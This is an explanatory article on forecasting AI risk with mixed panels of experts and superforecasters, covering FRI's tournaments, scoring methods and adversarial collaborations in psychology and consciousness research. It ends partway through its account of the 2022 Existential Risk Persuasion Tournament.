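# Mixed panels and adversarial collaborations between AI experts and trained forecasters

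## Why put AI experts and trained forecasters on the same questions

In a mixed panel, subject specialists and generalist forecasters with a record of accuracy answer the same questions about the future. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has run the main panels of this kind on artificial intelligence since 2022. Members give probabilities for outcomes ranging from AI scores on standard tests to human extinction by 2100. In some panels the two groups also debate, and the organisers record who changes a forecast and by how much. In adversarial collaboration, a related method, people who disagree settle in advance what evidence would count, then gather or forecast it together, often with a neutral moderator.

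Policy debates about AI rest on beliefs that people seldom put into numbers. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), made this point to Luisa Rodriguez in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Speakers at congressional hearings assume that the risk is big enough to matter, and hardly anyone states the probability they start from. Karger wanted to publish what experts and forecasters each believe, so that others could say where they differ, while allowing that both groups might be wrong. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%, with the widest disagreement on AI, according to FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

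### What each group knows

Domain experts know the technology, but the label covers many kinds of people. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes recruiting highly cited computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers for a recurring survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). FRI's 2023 adversarial collaboration drew its experts who were worried about AI risk from a narrower circle. According to FRI's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, they came by referral from staff of the funder, Open Philanthropy, and from the effective altruism community, which has long been concerned with AI risk. A gap between "experts" and "superforecasters" therefore depends partly on whom the organisers invited.

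Superforecasters earn their title through measured accuracy in forecasting tournaments. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes these as competitions on level terms that reveal who gives the more accurate probabilities on which topics. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, funded five university teams to compete in ACE, a tournament on world affairs. One question, cited in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, was whether the Turkish government would release the imprisoned Kurdish leader Abdullah Ocalan before 1 April 2013. Most questions had an answer within 12 months. The Good Judgment Project, the team of the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won every year, and each year it named the most accurate 2% of its volunteers "superforecasters". Murphy and colleagues keep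 that rule and also admit people with excellent records on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site.

Superforecasters were picked from the top 2% of a forecasting contest, and even a contest of pure guessing has a top 2%. Stronger evidence of skill comes from their later results. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that they stayed accurate year after year instead of sliding back towards the average. Their mean error score was about half that of untrained volunteers who worked alone, but they also worked in elite teams, so some of the lead may come from the teams rather than individual skill. The record covers questions up to about two years ahead, mostly about geopolitics, so it does not show how well the same people can judge what software will do in 2040.

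It also does not show that generalists beat specialists. The 2019 chapter repeats a well-known claim that amateur forecasters were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to classified information. The study behind that figure compared the Good Judgment Project's best statistical blend of forecasts, which drew on ordinary volunteers as well as superforecasters, with a prediction market in which analysts traded contracts whose price served as the probability. *Comparing superforecasting and the intelligence community*, by Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, puts the margin at 34.7% over 139 questions. Both work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, and they say that no data compare individual superforecasters with individual analysts. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review by technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022) for the research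 consultancy Arb, notes that a market of amateur forecasters did about as well as the analysts' market. Much of the gap may therefore come from how the forecasts were combined. The reviewers also suspected, with only 40% confidence, that expertise helps more in machine learning than in other fields, because predicting new capabilities requires some understanding of how they arise.

Knowing a subject and forecasting it are different skills. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* notes that weather forecasters appear to be especially well calibrated, meaning that events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. The paper ties calibration to how often people get feedback on their predictions. An AI researcher who has never had a prediction scored lacks that feedback, and a superforecaster who has never trained a model lacks the researcher's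 knowledge. The hope behind a mixed panel is that each can supply what the other is missing.

### Turning an opinion into a forecast

Words such as "likely" are too vague for forecasts. In 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff thought the planned invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had roughly a 30% chance of success, and told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance". According to Mellers and colleagues, Kennedy apparently took this to mean better odds. A probability forecast replaces such phrases with a number from 0 (certain not to happen) to 1 (certain to happen), or the equivalent percentage.

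A forecast is only useful if someone can later say what happened. A resolution criterion is the rule, fixed in advance, for deciding that. *Compromising improves forecasting* includes a 2011 tournament question on whether Joseph Kabila would remain president of the Democratic Republic of the Congo through 31 January 2012. The answer to that question leaves little room for dispute. Clear criteria are harder to write for questions about AI. Murphy and colleagues give their panelists detailed criteria but still had to drop a question about AI in school lessons because respondents had misread it.

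Researchers usually summarize a group's forecasts with the median, which is the middle forecast when they are sorted by size. If five people say 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 60%, the median is 1%, while the average is 13%, almost entirely because of one person. The median is steadier, but it can hide large changes in individual forecasts. If the person at 60% dropped to 6%, the median would still be 1%.

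A conditional forecast is the probability a person gives to one event, assuming another has happened. Researchers use such forecasts to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's view of a larger question. In an example from FRI, a skeptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 1% and the chance of some nearer event at 20%. The skeptic's forecast of catastrophe would rise to 3.37% if the nearer event occurred and fall to 0.41% if it didn't. Weighted by 20% and 80%, these average back to 1% (0.2 × 3.37 + 0.8 × 0.41 ≈ 1.0). A person whose conditional forecasts fail this check holds inconsistent beliefs.

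### Scoring, and measuring movement

The Brier score measures how far a forecast missed. Take the probability, subtract it from the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) and square the result. Lower is better. In 2022 the XPT's participants forecast when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-level performance in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome 2.3% and domain experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Treated as single forecasts, those figures score as follows:

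| | Forecast | Score, since it happened | Score if it had not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | (1 − 0.023)² = 0.955 | 0.0005 |
| Domain experts | 8.6% | (1 − 0.086)² = 0.835 | 0.007 |
| Someone who says 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The experts did less badly than the forecasters, but both groups did far worse than someone who guessed 50%. Still, one question is weak evidence of skill. Events that a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 times, so tournaments need many questions.

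Squaring the error also encourages forecasters to report what they believe. Someone who believes that the probability is p but reports q can expect a score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². That sum is smallest when q equals p, so overstating or understating confidence worsens the score on average. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule, and LEAP's organisers tie rewards to rules of this kind. Some researchers add the squared errors for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles the score on a two-way question, so comparing scores across studies requires knowing which version each study uses.

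Percentage points can be a misleading measure of how far people change their minds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, p/(1 − p), so 20% becomes 0.25, or 1 to 4. The log odds are the logarithm of the odds. A rise from 1% to 2% looks trivial beside a rise from 50% to 67%, yet each roughly doubles the odds, a step of about 0.7 in natural log odds. Log odds suit the study of persuasion because under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, evidence multiplies a person's odds by a factor that depends on the evidence, not on where the person started. Two people who start at 1% and 50% and read the same evidence in the same way should therefore move the same distance in log odds but very different distances in percentage points.

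The form of the question can also change the answer. When FRI surveyed the public about extinction, people who answered in odds gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the tournament's participants were probably less susceptible to this effect but had no figure for how much less. Very small probabilities from any group therefore deserve some suspicion.

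### Base rates and the details of the case

Forecasters commonly estimate a probability in two ways. The outside view starts from a base rate, which is how often the event occurred in a class of similar past cases, called the reference class. The inside view starts from the details of the case itself. For the Kabila question, the outside view would begin with the share of sitting presidents who lose office within a few months, and the inside view with Congo's army, opposition and election calendar. The Good Judgment Project taught volunteers to consider several reference classes before turning to the details. This was one part of a training course whose graduates were 6% to 11% more accurate than untrained forecasters each year, as Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023) report in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*.

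The routine depends on finding good precedents, and the same paper notes that these are hard to find in geopolitics. The Cuban Missile Crisis is a precedent for Russian nuclear threats over Ukraine, but circumstances in 2023 differed from those in 1962. Good precedents are even harder to find for advanced AI. In FRI's 2023 collaboration, the skeptics, most of them superforecasters, relied on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which is inside-view reasoning. But they also had a precedent: the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, such as large mammals on most continents. The assumption of slow change and the extinction precedent are both outside views, but they support opposite conclusions. Telling everyone to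 start from base rates would therefore not end the dispute, because the two groups would still have to agree on which kind of past event AI should be compared to.

### Three ways to run a panel

In a team tournament with persuasion, many people forecast many questions, exchange written arguments and revise their forecasts. The XPT had 169 participants and 172 questions, and FRI offered bonuses for persuasive arguments and for predicting what other participants would say. With this many people and questions, researchers can compare the two groups' accuracy as questions resolve, and they can measure how much forecasts changed during the debate. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion had not materially moved either side. The format is less effective at uncovering why people disagree. One participant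 recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback and having forgotten the topic by the time it came.

A small adversarial collaboration has few participants but lets them explore their disagreements in depth. FRI's 2023 study had 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed strongly, who spent eight weeks reading, talking online and by video, and searching together for cruxes. People who talk for that long can find out whether they differ over how soon AI will become powerful, what it would then do, or how well society would respond. Researchers can also track changes in forecasts, but with eleven people on each side, a few changes of mind can shift a median. Most of the questions resolve in 2030, so researchers can't assess accuracy on those until then, and participants chosen for their opposing views don't represent their professions.

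The third format is a standing panel, in which organisers survey the same people repeatedly without holding a debate. LEAP began in June 2025 with 339 experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* notes that its 60 superforecasters have records from earlier geopolitical tournaments. In the first three surveys, the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey and the median expert spent 44, and panelists wrote out their reasons. Questions with early deadlines build up a record of accuracy for each group, and repeated questions show how forecasts change. In the eighth survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panelists returned to a first-survey question about AI's impact on society by 2040. A change in their answers reflects a year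 of events and reading, but it cannot show whether an opponent's argument would have had any effect.

### Agreement, understanding and accuracy

A panel can be good without ending in consensus. It can achieve agreement, mutual understanding or accuracy without the other two. Agreement means that the forecasts have moved closer together, mutual understanding means that each side can state the other's case fairly, and accuracy means that the forecasts come close to what happens.

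FRI found that participants in the 2023 collaboration could summarise each other's arguments well but barely converged. In the interview with Rodriguez, Karger saw no evidence that 1,000 hours of work would have brought them to agreement when 50 to 100 had not.

People can also come to agree through deference, without understanding the reasons. One of the most informative cruxes for both camps in that study was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. FRI's preferred explanation is that a shift among trusted people would signal important new information. That may be a sensible way to form a belief, but a person can adopt respected colleagues' new forecast without understanding the argument that persuaded them.

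The Olympiad forecasts show that agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. Both groups thought an AI was very unlikely to win a gold medal by 2025. If debate had brought them both to 5%, their Brier score would still have been a poor 0.90.

Accuracy can also improve without agreement. Few participants in the XPT changed their minds, but FRI calculated that, on the questions that have resolved, their median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. Combining forecasts partly cancels individual errors in opposite directions, which is possible only if the forecasts differ. Panelists can still benefit from discussion. In each of the four years of the ACE tournament, forecasters who talked in teams were more accurate than those who worked alone. Mellers and colleagues credit the chance to share news, exchange reasons and debate the odds, none of which requires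 team members to settle on the same number.

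## Adversarial collaboration in psychology and consciousness science

Researchers who disagree usually argue in print, with a critique, a reply and the critic's answer to the reply. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who won the Nobel prize in economics, called this "angry science" in *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the online magazine Edge. He complained that critics tend to caricature a position, refute the weakest argument in the caricature and declare the whole position destroyed. He proposed that opponents run a study together instead, a practice he named adversarial collaboration.

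Psychologists were using adversarial collaboration by 1988, when Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, who had reached opposite conclusions about goal setting, published four joint experiments with Edwin Locke as mediator. When Kahneman and two co-authors presented the method as new in 2001, Locke told them about the earlier work. The journal that had published their paper then printed an *Erratum* (2001) acknowledging that the method, "though good, is not new".

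### The steps

A collaboration of this kind usually runs as follows:

1. The opponents state their rival claims and look for a case in which they expect different results.
2. They agree on a test, and each says beforehand how they would interpret the possible results, including unwelcome ones.
3. They appoint an arbiter whom both sides trust.
4. They preregister the study, which means depositing the predictions, methods and planned analyses in a public archive before the results are in.
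5. The arbiter or a neutral laboratory collects the data.
6. Everyone publishes one joint paper, with separate comments where they still disagree.

Except for preregistration, which was added later, the steps follow the protocol in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001). Several of its rules guard against likely bad behaviour. The arbiter writes down each side's predictions so that nobody can later misremember them. The arbiter also controls the data and may publish with only one of the opponents if the other refuses to cooperate. Both sides accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may then propose one more experiment, because people who dislike a result tend to think of good objections only after seeing it.

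The arbiter also has to manage conflict between the two sides. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, questioned 29 people who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, three of them as arbiters. Arbiters described pausing heated meetings and negotiating with each side in separate email threads. One analysed the data without knowing which experimental condition was which, to avoid favouring either side.

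### When two laboratories get opposite results

Latham and Erez disagreed about whether people work harder towards a goal they have helped to set. In their experiments, Latham had found that it made little difference, while Erez had found that it mattered. In a retrospective for SIOP, the professional society of industrial and organisational psychologists, Christopher Castille describes how they went through each other's studies with Locke present and listed everything that might explain the conflict. Erez had used group discussions of five or six people, and Latham had not. Erez's subjects were Israeli, while Latham's were American and Canadian. Latham also suspected that Erez's tasks had seemed less important to the people doing them.

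The results had differed mainly because the experimenters presented the goals differently. Erez's had simply told people what score to reach. Latham's had thanked them for coming, explained the task in a friendly way and assured them that the goal was difficult but attainable. When experimenters used Latham's approach, people given a goal did as well as people who had helped to choose one. Group discussion, culture and the importance of the task had little or no effect. A few other differences in procedure, such as whether subjects had already set a goal of their own, changed how committed people felt but not how well they performed. The published descriptions of the earlier experiments had left out much of this detail, so other researchers could hardly have found the explanation by reading them. Each of the three still wrote a separate commentary, and some disagreement remained.

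A later dispute about money and happiness also arose from a difference in method. Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that happiness rises with income up to about $75,000 a year and then levels off. They used more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey that asked yes-or-no questions about how people had felt the day before. Matthew Killingsworth reported in 2021 that happiness keeps rising well beyond $200,000. He had prompted 33,391 employed American adults on their smartphones, typically three times a day, to rate how they felt at that moment on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good".

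With Mellers as facilitator, the two sides agreed that both studies were sound and looked for a pattern that could produce both results. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and emotional well-being*, tested the idea that happiness stops rising with income only among an unhappy minority. They reanalyzed Killingsworth's ratings, comparing people at the same rank of happiness in different income brackets. At the 15th percentile of happiness, the slope of happiness against the logarithm of income was 1.90 below $100,000 and 0.34 above it, the latter statistically indistinguishable from zero. At the 30th percentile, the slope hardly changed, from 1.33 to 1.21. Among the happiest people, happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below it.

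This let each side see where it had gone wrong. Kahneman and Deaton had used survey questions that were too easy to answer positively. People with high incomes averaged 89% of the maximum score for positive feelings, so the questions could identify miserable people but could not distinguish contented people from delighted ones. Killingsworth had looked only at averages, in which the levelling off among the least happy people and the acceleration among the happiest cancelled out. All these effects are small. Median happiness differed by about five points out of 100 between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000.

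Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, found thin evidence for the resolution claimed in the paper's subtitle. The collaborators had taken the $100,000 threshold from the 2010 study, adjusted for inflation, and had not checked whether Killingsworth's data showed a bend at that point. Their method also allowed happiness among the least happy to jump suddenly at $100,000, which they did not mention and which does not fit their explanation. When Arslan let the data determine the shape of the curve, a bent line did not fit clearly better than a straight one. If happiness levelled off at all, it did so only above $200,000, where there are few data. Neither side had disputed the threshold, so neither had a reason to challenge it. Opponents check each other's claims where they disagree, but they can miss a mistake they share, just as both groups in the XPT underestimated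 AI's chances at the Mathematical Olympiad.

### Agreeing on the data but not on what they mean

The 2001 collaboration began with a well-known puzzle in which Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a woman named Linda as outspoken, bright and concerned with social justice. Most people thought Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, and psychologists call the mistake a conjunction error. Kahneman and Tversky thought people were judging how closely Linda resembled a typical feminist bank teller, not how many such people there are.

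Ralph Hertwig suspected that the wording partly caused the error. "And" can refer to everyone in two groups or only to the people who belong to both. For example, someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party invites both groups. Earlier research had also found that the error shrank when people estimated numbers of people instead of probabilities. Hertwig therefore proposed asking how many of 100 women like Linda are "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which is harder to misread. He predicted that the error would disappear with this wording, while Kahneman predicted that it would remain. Both expected it to disappear with a third wording, "bank tellers who are" feminists.

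Mellers collected the data from American students. Different groups estimated different categories, so nobody could notice the contradiction by comparing their own answers. These were the average estimates:

| Women out of 100 | Experiment 1: one unrelated category added | Experiment 2: nothing added | Experiment 3: five categories added and ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
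| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| "who are" | 34.6 | 23.1 | not tested |

In the first experiment, people made the error with all three wordings. Kahneman had correctly predicted the error for "and are", but neither man had predicted it for "who are". Hertwig then suggested removing an unrelated category, high school teachers, that each student had also had to estimate. Without it, people made the error only with plain "and", as Hertwig had originally predicted. Kahneman replied with an experiment that added five other categories and asked students to begin by ranking them, and people again made the error with "and are". Mellers and colleagues wrote that none of them had expected the results for "and are" to depend on whether other categories were included.

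They then explained the pattern differently. Kahneman thought that comparing several categories encourages quick judgments of resemblance, while a single category makes people read the words carefully. Hertwig pointed out that the extra categories had lowered the estimate for bank tellers from 21.4 to 14.3 but had barely changed the estimate for "and are". A researcher could therefore make the error appear or disappear by choosing which other categories to list. Hertwig conceded that ambiguity was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman conceded that people do not always judge by resemblance.

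Further work favoured Kahneman on the original question. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the study with a preregistered plan in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. According to the entry in FORRT's replication database, *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, they found the error again for Linda and no support for the idea that ambiguous wording causes it. They did not find the error for James, a second character in the original study, so the database classes the replication as mixed.

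A recent collaboration on politics also ended with more than one interpretation of the same results. Psychologists have long argued about whether conservatives hold their beliefs more rigidly than liberals, whether the two are equally rigid, or whether people at both extremes are more rigid than moderates. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, brought together researchers who had defended each view. They listed 44 ways to measure rigidity and discarded any that even one of them considered flawed or biased. The only measure left was how far people change a belief when they see evidence.

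The team first tested statements and sources on about 2,000 people to find ones that did not favour either side. Participants then rated the accuracy of political claims from 0 to 100. For example, some saw a claim that social liberals score higher on IQ tests than social conservatives, while others saw a matching claim that flattered fiscal conservatives. Everyone then read that university research supported the claim they had seen, and rated it again. A small change in rating counted as rigidity. A moderator who had not published a leading paper for any of the three views analysed the data.

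Across two preregistered studies with 6,181 people, liberals and conservatives differed little in how much they changed their ratings. Liberals raised their ratings by an average of 20.4 points in the first study and 14.7 in the second, compared with 17.7 and 12.8 for conservatives. In the combined data, people whose self-rated conservatism was one standard deviation above average changed their ratings by up to about one point less, and people one standard deviation more extreme than average changed theirs by 1.0 to 1.5 points less. The team found no reliable link between conservatism and rating changes when it measured conservatism by people's views on particular issues.

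The authors agreed on the size and direction of these effects. They also agreed that moderates were the least rigid, that the far right was the most rigid if any group was, and that differences this small have doubtful practical value. They disagreed about which theory the results supported. Supporters of the view that conservatives are more rigid could point out that the differences in the self-described measures were consistently in the direction they predicted, while supporters of symmetry could reply that those differences were close to zero.

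Bowes and colleagues had deliberately not set a threshold in advance for how large an effect would have to be to matter, because they considered any cut-off arbitrary and found no suitable benchmark in earlier research. This left the theoretical question open. If they had agreed to count anything under two points as no difference, the results would have supported the symmetry side. Their strict choice of measure also means that the results may not apply to the 43 measures they rejected.

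### Two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate Consortium tested two theories of how brain activity produces conscious experience, and set pass and fail criteria in advance. According to integrated information theory (IIT), consciousness is a network's capacity to influence itself, and proponents place the relevant network mainly at the back of the cortex. According to global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely in a burst of activity called ignition. On this theory, the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, plays a central part.

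Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the design and the rival predictions in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, with leading proponents of both global neuronal workspace theory and integrated information theory among the co-authors. Laboratories with no stake in either theory then collected and analysed the data. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results from 256 people in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. All participants viewed faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds.

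No single method shows both exactly where and exactly when the brain is active, so the consortium used three. It scanned 120 people with functional MRI, which locates activity precisely. It recorded magnetic fields from another 102, which gives precise timing. The remaining 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes already inside their skulls, which provide both, but only at the places where surgeons have put them. The main results were these:

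| | Integrated information theory | Global neuronal workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what a person sees? | At the back of the cortex: confirmed | In the prefrontal cortex: confirmed for the kind of thing seen, but not for which face or object it was, and doubtful for the direction it faced |
| What happens while an image stays in view? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image: confirmed for the kind of thing seen, but not for its direction | Prefrontal activity surges when the image appears and again when it disappears: only the first surge confirmed |
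| Which regions synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the image lasts: not found | Prefrontal and visual areas, briefly: not found with the planned measure, but found with an exploratory one |

The missing surge was the most serious failure for workspace theory. The theory's proponents had predicted a second surge of prefrontal activity when a face disappears and a blank screen replaces it, because the person's experience changes. In the main analysis, none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes recorded both surges. The same analysis found the pattern at 10 electrodes elsewhere in the brain, so the method could detect it.

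Integrated information theory's most serious failure was the lack of lasting synchrony between areas at the back of the cortex. The electrodes detected only brief synchrony, mostly at lower frequencies than the proponents had predicted. But one of the main analyses had only 12 electrodes in the earliest visual areas, which were needed to test the prediction, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Sparse electrode coverage could therefore more easily explain this failure than the missing surge.

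Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence. The proponents of each theory wrote their own interpretations, which appear alongside the consortium's. The workspace proponents have also published their reading of the data elsewhere, according to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*. Neither side had to give up its theory. Each theory has a mathematical or computational core and a separate claim about which parts of the brain carry it out, and the experiment tested only the claim about the brain. As the consortium acknowledged, a theorist can change that claim and keep the core. Proponents of both theories have since signed up for another test. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes planned experiments on monkeys and mice. Its co-authors include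 Giulio Tononi, who created integrated information theory, and Lionel Naccache, a workspace theorist.

The gap between a theory's core and its testable claims also contributed to a public dispute. In September 2023, a few months after the consortium announced its first results, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They objected to news reports that treated it as a leading, well-tested theory, and argued that the experiments had not tested its central claims. The theory's defenders rejected the charge, and even some of its critics thought the word was too strong. An adversarial collaboration can commit only its own members to an interpretation in advance. The signatories had never accepted the agreement about what the experiment would show, and they felt free to dispute it.

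### Whether participants change their minds

Kahneman predicted in the Edge lecture that the consciousness theorists would go back on their promise to take unfavourable results seriously. He thought that "people simply don't change their minds about anything that matters".

This view came from a dispute Kahneman had with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, about 40 years before the lecture, over the role of attention in a visual effect. Kahneman would design an experiment, and Treisman would agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory. He would get that result, and within minutes she would find a convincing reason why it fitted her theory after all. He did the same when she finally designed a test of his view and it went against him, and he joked that an unwelcome result adds 15 points to a person's IQ.

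He did not think either of them had been dishonest. Before an experiment, it is hard to think of the extra assumption that would reconcile a theory with a result it seems to rule out, so a person agrees that the test is fair. Once the result is known, it is much easier to work backwards and find that assumption. People who then break their commitments sincerely believe that they have noticed a flaw in the test.

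Kahneman also gave an example of his own stubbornness. One chapter of his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* relied on experiments in which slight cues changed people's behaviour, such as a study in which people prompted to think of old age walked more slowly. When other researchers could not reproduce many of these findings, he publicly retracted the chapter. Yet he could not name any important opinion he had changed as a result, and said that his beliefs remained even though the evidence was gone.

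The survey of former participants is a little more encouraging. About 34% reported some change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. But no respondent told Isch and colleagues that the results had favoured the opponent, and five complained that their opponents had not changed their views enough. These figures probably make the method look better than it is. The researchers contacted 87 people and heard from 29, all of whom had finished or nearly finished a collaboration. They also relied on people's memories of their earlier beliefs instead of measuring beliefs before and after.

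The same people were enthusiastic about the method. Of the 29, 27 would do it again, nine of them only in particular circumstances. Most thought the joint study better than their other work, and nobody thought it worse. Serious personal conflict was rare. Kahneman, too, ended most of his collaborations on friendlier terms than he had begun them. He spent six or seven years on a joint paper with Gary Klein, a psychologist who admired the expert intuition that Kahneman distrusted. They agreed on three conditions under which people should trust an expert's intuition, but neither changed his general attitude toward experts.

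The main argument for the method is that it produces better tests, whether or not it persuades the people who run them. Kahneman thought that researchers choose experiments likely to support their own views, often without realising it, while an opponent pushes for the experiments most likely to contradict those views. In the three experimental collaborations he described in the lecture, both sides made predictions that failed, and he came to see this as a good outcome because it exposed weaknesses in both theories. Other scientists can then watch how each side responds, and they will notice if a theory's author makes a new excuse after every result, even if the author does not.

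Isch and colleagues, who include two of the method's best-known advocates, Philip Tetlock and Cory Clark, add that preregistration and open data do not solve this problem on their own. A like-minded team can preregister a biased measure, but in an adversarial collaboration an opponent can veto it, as happened to nearly all of the 44 measures of rigidity. Some disputes also arise because two groups use the same word for different things, which they may discover only when they have to design a study together.

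Few researchers try adversarial collaboration, however. American Scientist's *Teams of Rivals* (2025) attributes this to a system that rewards novelty and protects established interests. Adversarial collaborations take more work than ordinary studies and tend to produce small, qualified findings, which are less exciting to journal editors. Isch and colleagues also suspect that people who privately doubt their own theories are the least likely to take part. If so, the method is used mostly for disputes in which both sides have a reasonable case, rather than to test the weak theories it could most easily expose.

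### What does not carry over to long-run AI risk

When Hertwig disliked the result of the first Linda experiment, he could propose another. People who disagree about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100 cannot settle the question with an experiment, and they cannot wait for the outcome. FRI's 2023 study of AI risk therefore used conditional forecasts about nearer events instead. These forecasts partly fulfil the second step of the psychologists' method, because they record in advance what would change a person's mind and by how much.

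Forecasting questions about near-term events are a weaker test than an experiment. Isch and colleagues note that even in the social sciences, a single crucial experiment can rarely decide between two theories. The consciousness researchers at least agreed on what each theory implied for prefrontal activity when an image disappeared. No accepted theory links an event in 2030 to a catastrophe decades later, so participants have to judge the connection themselves, and two who agree completely about what happened can still move their forecasts in opposite directions.

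The delay also gives people more time to explain away a result. Treisman did so within minutes, and participants in an AI study may have seven years. Written conditional forecasts cannot prevent this, but they make it visible. If a participant said in 2023 that a certain event would triple their estimate of the risk, but leaves the estimate unchanged when the event happens, they will have to explain what they overlooked.

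## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Before the 2023 study of AI risk, the researchers who now run FRI worked on a much broader project. In the summer of 2021, Karger and Tetlock applied for a grant to have experts and accurate forecasters estimate the chances of several kinds of global disaster. The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published such estimates in *The Precipice*, and many people cited them although they were one person's opinion. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger recalls finding scattered reports and a hasty conference survey, but nothing that had asked many experts about all these risks together.

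The team spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to extinction. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining alive. Forecasting ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The organisers published a report of about 800 pages in July 2023, and Karger and colleagues published the journal version in the *International Journal of Forecasting* in 2025.

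### Who took part

*Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers' 2022 call for volunteers, invited people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally". Volunteers had to spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. Pay ranged from $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy, and participants received a short course in forecasting. The organisers also wrote to universities, companies and think tanks, and about 500 people applied. Two analysts judged applicants' expertise from their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements.

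The tournament had 169 participants, of whom 80 were experts and 89 were superforecasters. Some published accounts, including some of FRI's own, reverse these two numbers, but the full report's breakdown of the experts by field adds up to 80: 32 specialists in AI, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk, 9 in climate, and 15 people who studied long-run risks in general. AI had the most experts because it had the most questions.

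These experts were not a representative sample of their professions. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 44% had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working on existential risk, compared with 11%. People who already worry about extinction are more likely to spend a summer discussing it, which would raise the experts' estimates. Karger pointed out that the most worried experts might have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to take part. The superforecasters were self-selected too. Three of those Karger approached declined because they thought the experts were wrong and did not expect to enjoy the questions. Their absence probably raised the superforecasters' estimates.

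### Four stages and three kinds of reward

Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up of either superforecasters or experts from all the fields, and revised their forecasts after discussion. In the third stage, the organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts. In the fourth stage, each mixed team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants explained their reasoning at every stage, and the explanations and debates came to more than five million words.

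The tournament had 59 questions. Many required separate forecasts for several dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2100, which is probably why FRI later counted 172. Every participant had to answer the questions about extinction and catastrophe, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions on topics such as the cost of training the largest AI system.

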